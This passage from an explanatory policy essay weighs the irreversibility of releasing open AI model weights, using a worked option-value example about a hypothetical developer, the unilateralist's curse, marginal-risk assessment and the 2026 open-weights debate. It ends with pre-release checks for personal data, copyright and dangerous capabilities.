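If it waits, it gets 6 in the first period. There is then a 90% chance of good news, after which it publishes the weights and gets 10. If the news is bad, it keeps hosting the model and gets 6:

6 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 15.6.

*H* does not appear in this sum because Northgate never publishes a dangerous model. Releasing now is better only if 20 − 0.1*H* is more than 15.6, which means *H* must be below 44.

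Now suppose Northgate could recall the weights. It would get 10 in the first period, then either 10 again or, after a recall, 6 from hosting. The expected result is 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 19.6, however large *H* is. Releasing immediately would then always beat waiting, so the limit of 44 exists only because a recall is impossible.

| Loss *H* | Release now | Wait, then decide | Never release |
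|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 15.6 | 12 |
| 44 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 12 |
| 60 | 14 | 15.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 12 | 15.6 | 12 |
| 200 | 0 | 15.6 | 12 |

The row for 60 shows the mistake that Arrow, Fisher and Henry warned about. A company that compared only "now" with "never" would publish, because 14 is more than 12, and would overlook the better choice of waiting. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a rule that avoids this mistake: act now only if the gain from acting now instead of never exceeds the gain from being able to decide later. Here those gains are 8 − 0.1*H* and 3.6, so the limit is again 44.

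### Which of these numbers are guesses?

All of these figures are guesses, including those for the two benefits. Putting deaths and cheaper software into the same units is as much a moral judgement as a measurement.

The limit on acceptable loss is 4/*p* + 4, where *p* is the chance of danger. The limit is 44 if the chance is 10%, 404 if it is 1%, and 4,004 if it is 0.1%. If two experts' estimates of the chance differ by a factor of ten, their limits will therefore differ by nearly as much.

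The example also assumes that Northgate learns in time whether the model is dangerous. If its tests catch only 80% of dangerous models, with no false alarms, waiting protects people less and the limit rises to 54. If they catch only half, waiting is never the best choice, and Northgate should publish now if *H* is below 80 and never publish if *H* is above 80. Poor tests therefore weaken the case for a delay, but they don't justify publishing a model that could do enormous damage.

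Option value does not always determine the decision. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people demanded a large discount to commit before they could learn more.

Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking how much an effect would fade by itself and how much people could reverse it if they tried.

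Takedowns can make a release partly reversible in this sense. If Northgate and the hosts could prevent 90% of the loss by removing the model after bad news, the limit in the example would rise from 44 to 400. A 90% reduction may be realistic for harm from casual users, but not if one capable attacker could cause most of the damage.

### If someone else will publish an equal model anyway

Developers often argue that withholding a model achieves nothing because a competitor will publish something similar. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a version of this argument in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He wanted Anthropic to offer its restricted Mythos model to everyone because "open models are available anyhow".

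Let *r* be the chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model at the same time, whatever Northgate does. In that case the loss happens anyway, so Northgate's release adds a loss only if the rival holds back. Releasing now brings 4.4 more in benefits than waiting (20 minus 15.6), so it is better if

4.4 > 0.1 × (1 − *r*) × *H*, or *H* < 44/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 50%, the limit doubles to 88. If it is 90%, the limit is 440.

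This calculation includes the rival's model in the harm but not in the benefits. If the rival publishes an equally good model, the public already has most of what Northgate's release would provide. The remaining benefit may be mainly Northgate's market share, which matters to its shareholders but is a poor reason to put the public at risk. If the rival's model supplied all the same benefits, Northgate's decision would matter only when the rival did not release its model, and the limit would return to 44.

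Acting on the argument can also make it true. Suppose *H* is 200 and several developers each estimate *r* at 90%. All of them publish, because 200 is below 440. If they could trust one another to wait, *r* would be close to zero and each would prefer to wait.

Even when a similar model is certain to appear, some people may get access to it before others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models attackers and defenders racing to find a substitute for the withheld model. Suppose attackers take three months on average and defenders take a year. If each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, 14% of attackers would still lack one after six months, compared with 61% of defenders. Withholding the model would then mostly delay defenders, though it would mostly delay attackers if the averages were reversed.

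Commey argues that even when attackers are faster, casual misuse or an irreversible loss can outweigh the help that release gives defenders. He compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions. His examples from real releases show what a review would need to measure, but he did not use them to set the numbers in his model.

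### Refusing to release can have lasting costs too

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. American officials considered restricting Chinese open models. Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

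The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous because it weakens competition, leaves customers dependent on a few suppliers, and means that a single failure or break-in can affect everyone. Huang told Axios much the same. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or services for open models, and Huang says that free AI is good for chip sales. Their interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it.

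Withholding weights also disadvantages people far from these companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. Elsewhere, an organisation may have to choose between running a small open model and sending its data abroad. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* notes that researchers can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model that the company has since retired.

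Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that ending American releases would push users towards Chinese models, which it reports made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States and China could agree on safety standards more easily if both published leading open models. He wants the American government to commit tens of billions of dollars to companies whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety.

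If waiting one period does lasting damage of *L*, the limit on *H* in the worked example rises to 44 + 10*L*, which is 64 when *L* is 2. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where acting early can waste money that can't be recovered and waiting can cause irreversible warming.

*L* is probably small when one developer waits a few months for test results, especially if people can already download other good models. It could be much larger under a permanent ban on all open releases, which could leave a few companies in control. The argument about concentrated power is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a delay. It still applies to some extent to a delay with no end date, since a developer that earns money from hosting has less and less reason to publish.

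### Compared with what?

Many supporters of open weights think that the right test is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia may look alarming in a test but add nothing. Kapoor and colleagues, who wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for measuring marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and their resources.
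2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defences could improve.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Their own assessments of marginal risk didn't always favour release. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers and defenders already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models let people without technical skills produce images of a particular person.

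Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't decide a release by itself. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing or the drawbacks of not releasing. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which matter more when a release can't be undone. Low marginal risk is a weaker defence against privacy claims, since Ana's address may be only in Northgate's model.

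### Small risks add up

A series of releases can add up to an unacceptable risk even if each one is acceptable by itself. Suppose every developer follows the rule that a new model may be at most 10% more dangerous than the best one already public. Without anyone breaking the rule, the latest model can be 2.6 times as dangerous as the original after ten releases and 6.7 times as dangerous after 20.

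Developers could guard against this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date. This comparison can show whether defences have kept up with the whole series of models, though it can't prove that stopping now would help, since the earlier models remain public. Tse and colleagues build this idea into their framework by weighing the danger of a release against society's ability to withstand it. A model might then be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable once people have fixed the software it can attack.

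### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

Several developers can each make an honest judgement and still publish too much between them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose *N* developers could each publish a similar model, and each estimates whether doing so would benefit the world. Their estimates contain random errors, and each publishes if its own estimate is positive. If publishing would in fact be harmful, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one publishes is

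1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each developer's chance of publishing, *p*, is about 16%. The chance that at least one publishes rises to about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. This happens even though no developer in the model is greedy or careless, because the one with the most optimistic error determines the outcome.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. If people could have removed the rabbits easily, Austin's mistake would have mattered far less.

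Something similar can happen with AI models. *Beyond the Binary* describes how Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk in 2025, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't measure how much a model can help with weapons, so DeepSeek's decision may not have been a mistake, but there was no common standard for judging it.

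A vote would help if developers respected it. In a group of five with the figures above, requiring a majority to agree lowers the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 3%. Developers that can't hold a vote could each require a larger expected benefit before publishing, and raise that requirement as the number of capable developers grows. In 1974 American biologists went further and paused a new kind of genetic research until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the next year. National laws solve only part of the problem, because the most optimistic country can still allow a release that affects all the others.

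The formula probably exaggerates the effect for AI, because developers use many of the same tests and tend to make the same errors. Commercial pressure increases the effect by giving all of them a reason to be optimistic.

Too much conformity is also a risk. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues would presumably have objected. They suspect that people remember such successes better than the failures. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If ten agencies each had a veto over every open model, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the public would lose many useful models.

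### Who has to prove what?

By 2026 hardly anyone in the debate disputed that a release is irreversible. Participants disagreed about how much evidence should be needed to stop a release and who should have to provide it.

The signatories of the open letter want evaluation and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That makes sense for a hosted model, whose developer can respond to the first incident. If an open model has to cause harm before anyone acts, its developer learns of the harm only when it is too late to withdraw the model. In the worked example, waiting for harm is the right approach only if *H* is below 44. The signatories' position would be stronger if they accepted dangerous test results before release as a demonstration of harm.

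Huang told Axios that companies should make powerful models safe through testing and quick fixes instead of restricting access from the start. Quick fixes could work for Mythos, the hosted model he used as an example, but not for downloaded copies of a model. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access*, he called for both open and closed leading models.

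Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls the company the most prominent holdout. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

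Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to base decisions on the results. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access generally favours defenders. He fears that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Anthropic sells closed models and might gain from rules that are expensive for others to follow, but the tests would also apply to its own models, and his proposal would exempt less capable models.

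In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) supports open weights but accepts that release could be the last point at which anyone can control a catastrophically dangerous model. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophe much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed this line, though he expected one eventually would. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a simpler rule that nobody should release the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction.

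Other proposals put the burden of proof on developers. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers and others can manage the risks. Approved researchers could get access to more dangerous models with scientific value, as they do with medical databases. The paper adds that some models might never be safe enough to publish. Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, would allow full release only for models in the green zone described earlier. They argue that the limit for a dangerous ability should be lower for open models than for hosted ones, but they give no formula for setting it.

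It seems reasonable to let the burden of proof depend on how much harm a release could do. The developer of a small translation model shouldn't have to prove that it is harmless. But if tests suggest that a model could help a beginner cause a pandemic, its developer should have to show that it can't before releasing the weights, because nobody will be able to undo the release.

### What to check for personal data

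Option value is high for personal data, because retraining reaches every copy only if it happens before release. Before it publishes a model, Northgate should

- remove addresses, telephone numbers and similar details from the training data, along with duplicates;
- try to extract personal data from the weights themselves, with all filters switched off;
- repeat these tests after compressing and lightly retraining the model, since either can bring back data that had seemed to be gone;
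- give people time to object, and finish any retraining before it publishes the weights.

Northgate could also plant invented addresses in the training data and see whether the model repeats them. This would show how often a detail has to appear before the model memorises it.

No test can rule out leaks for everyone. If Northgate tests 3,000 people at random and finds no leaks, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. With ten million people in the training data, up to 10,000 could still be exposed. The tests are more useful for deciding which kinds of data to remove than for assuring any one person that they are safe. A hosted period helps only the few people who think to check the model for their own data.

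### What to check for copyrighted works

Northgate should find out where its training data came from and whether the owners had reserved their rights. It should then measure how much of each well-known or frequently copied work the model can reproduce, and seek licences that also cover hosts, users and makers of derivatives.

A developer can roughly estimate the cost of a mistake. Suppose it finds that its model has memorised 500 books. At $3,000 each, the rate in Anthropic's settlement over pirated copies, licences would cost $1.5 million. Retraining a model like gpt-oss-120b might cost $4.2 million, by the estimate given earlier, so licensing could be cheaper. However, the settlement did not cover the release of a model, so owners might ask for much more. If they sued in the United States instead, statutory damages could reach $150,000 per book, or $75 million in total.

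Delaying release is worth less for copyright harm than for privacy or safety harm, because money can compensate for the loss. Courts may need years to decide whether weights count as copies, but Northgate can find out what its model has memorised much sooner. If an owner refuses to license a work, Northgate should remove it from the training data and retrain the model before release.

### What to check for dangerous capabilities

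Northgate should test the most dangerous version of the model that a skilled group could make from it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who use ready-made tools to groups with resources like a developer's. The tests should assume the strongest group, because ordinary users can download whatever that group publishes. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows as models get larger.

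Outside testers need full access to the weights for this work. They should retrain other public models in the same way, since a fair measure of marginal risk compares the worst version of each. Northgate should also leave a margin for later improvements, which *Superintelligence Strategy* warns can make a model much more capable than it was in the first tests.

Before testing starts, Northgate should write down which results would stop the release. Otherwise, commercial pressure may determine what counts as acceptable. If the results are unclear, it should wait only for something specific, such as a better test or a fix for vulnerable software. If nothing like that is coming, it has to choose between releasing the weights now and never releasing them, and a small chance of mass deaths is a strong reason not to release them.

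One failed check is enough reason to hold back the whole model, because publishing the weights releases everything they contain. Fixing one problem can also change the results of other checks. If Northgate retrains the model to remove Ana's address, it produces new weights and needs to repeat the relevant biology and hacking tests before publishing them.
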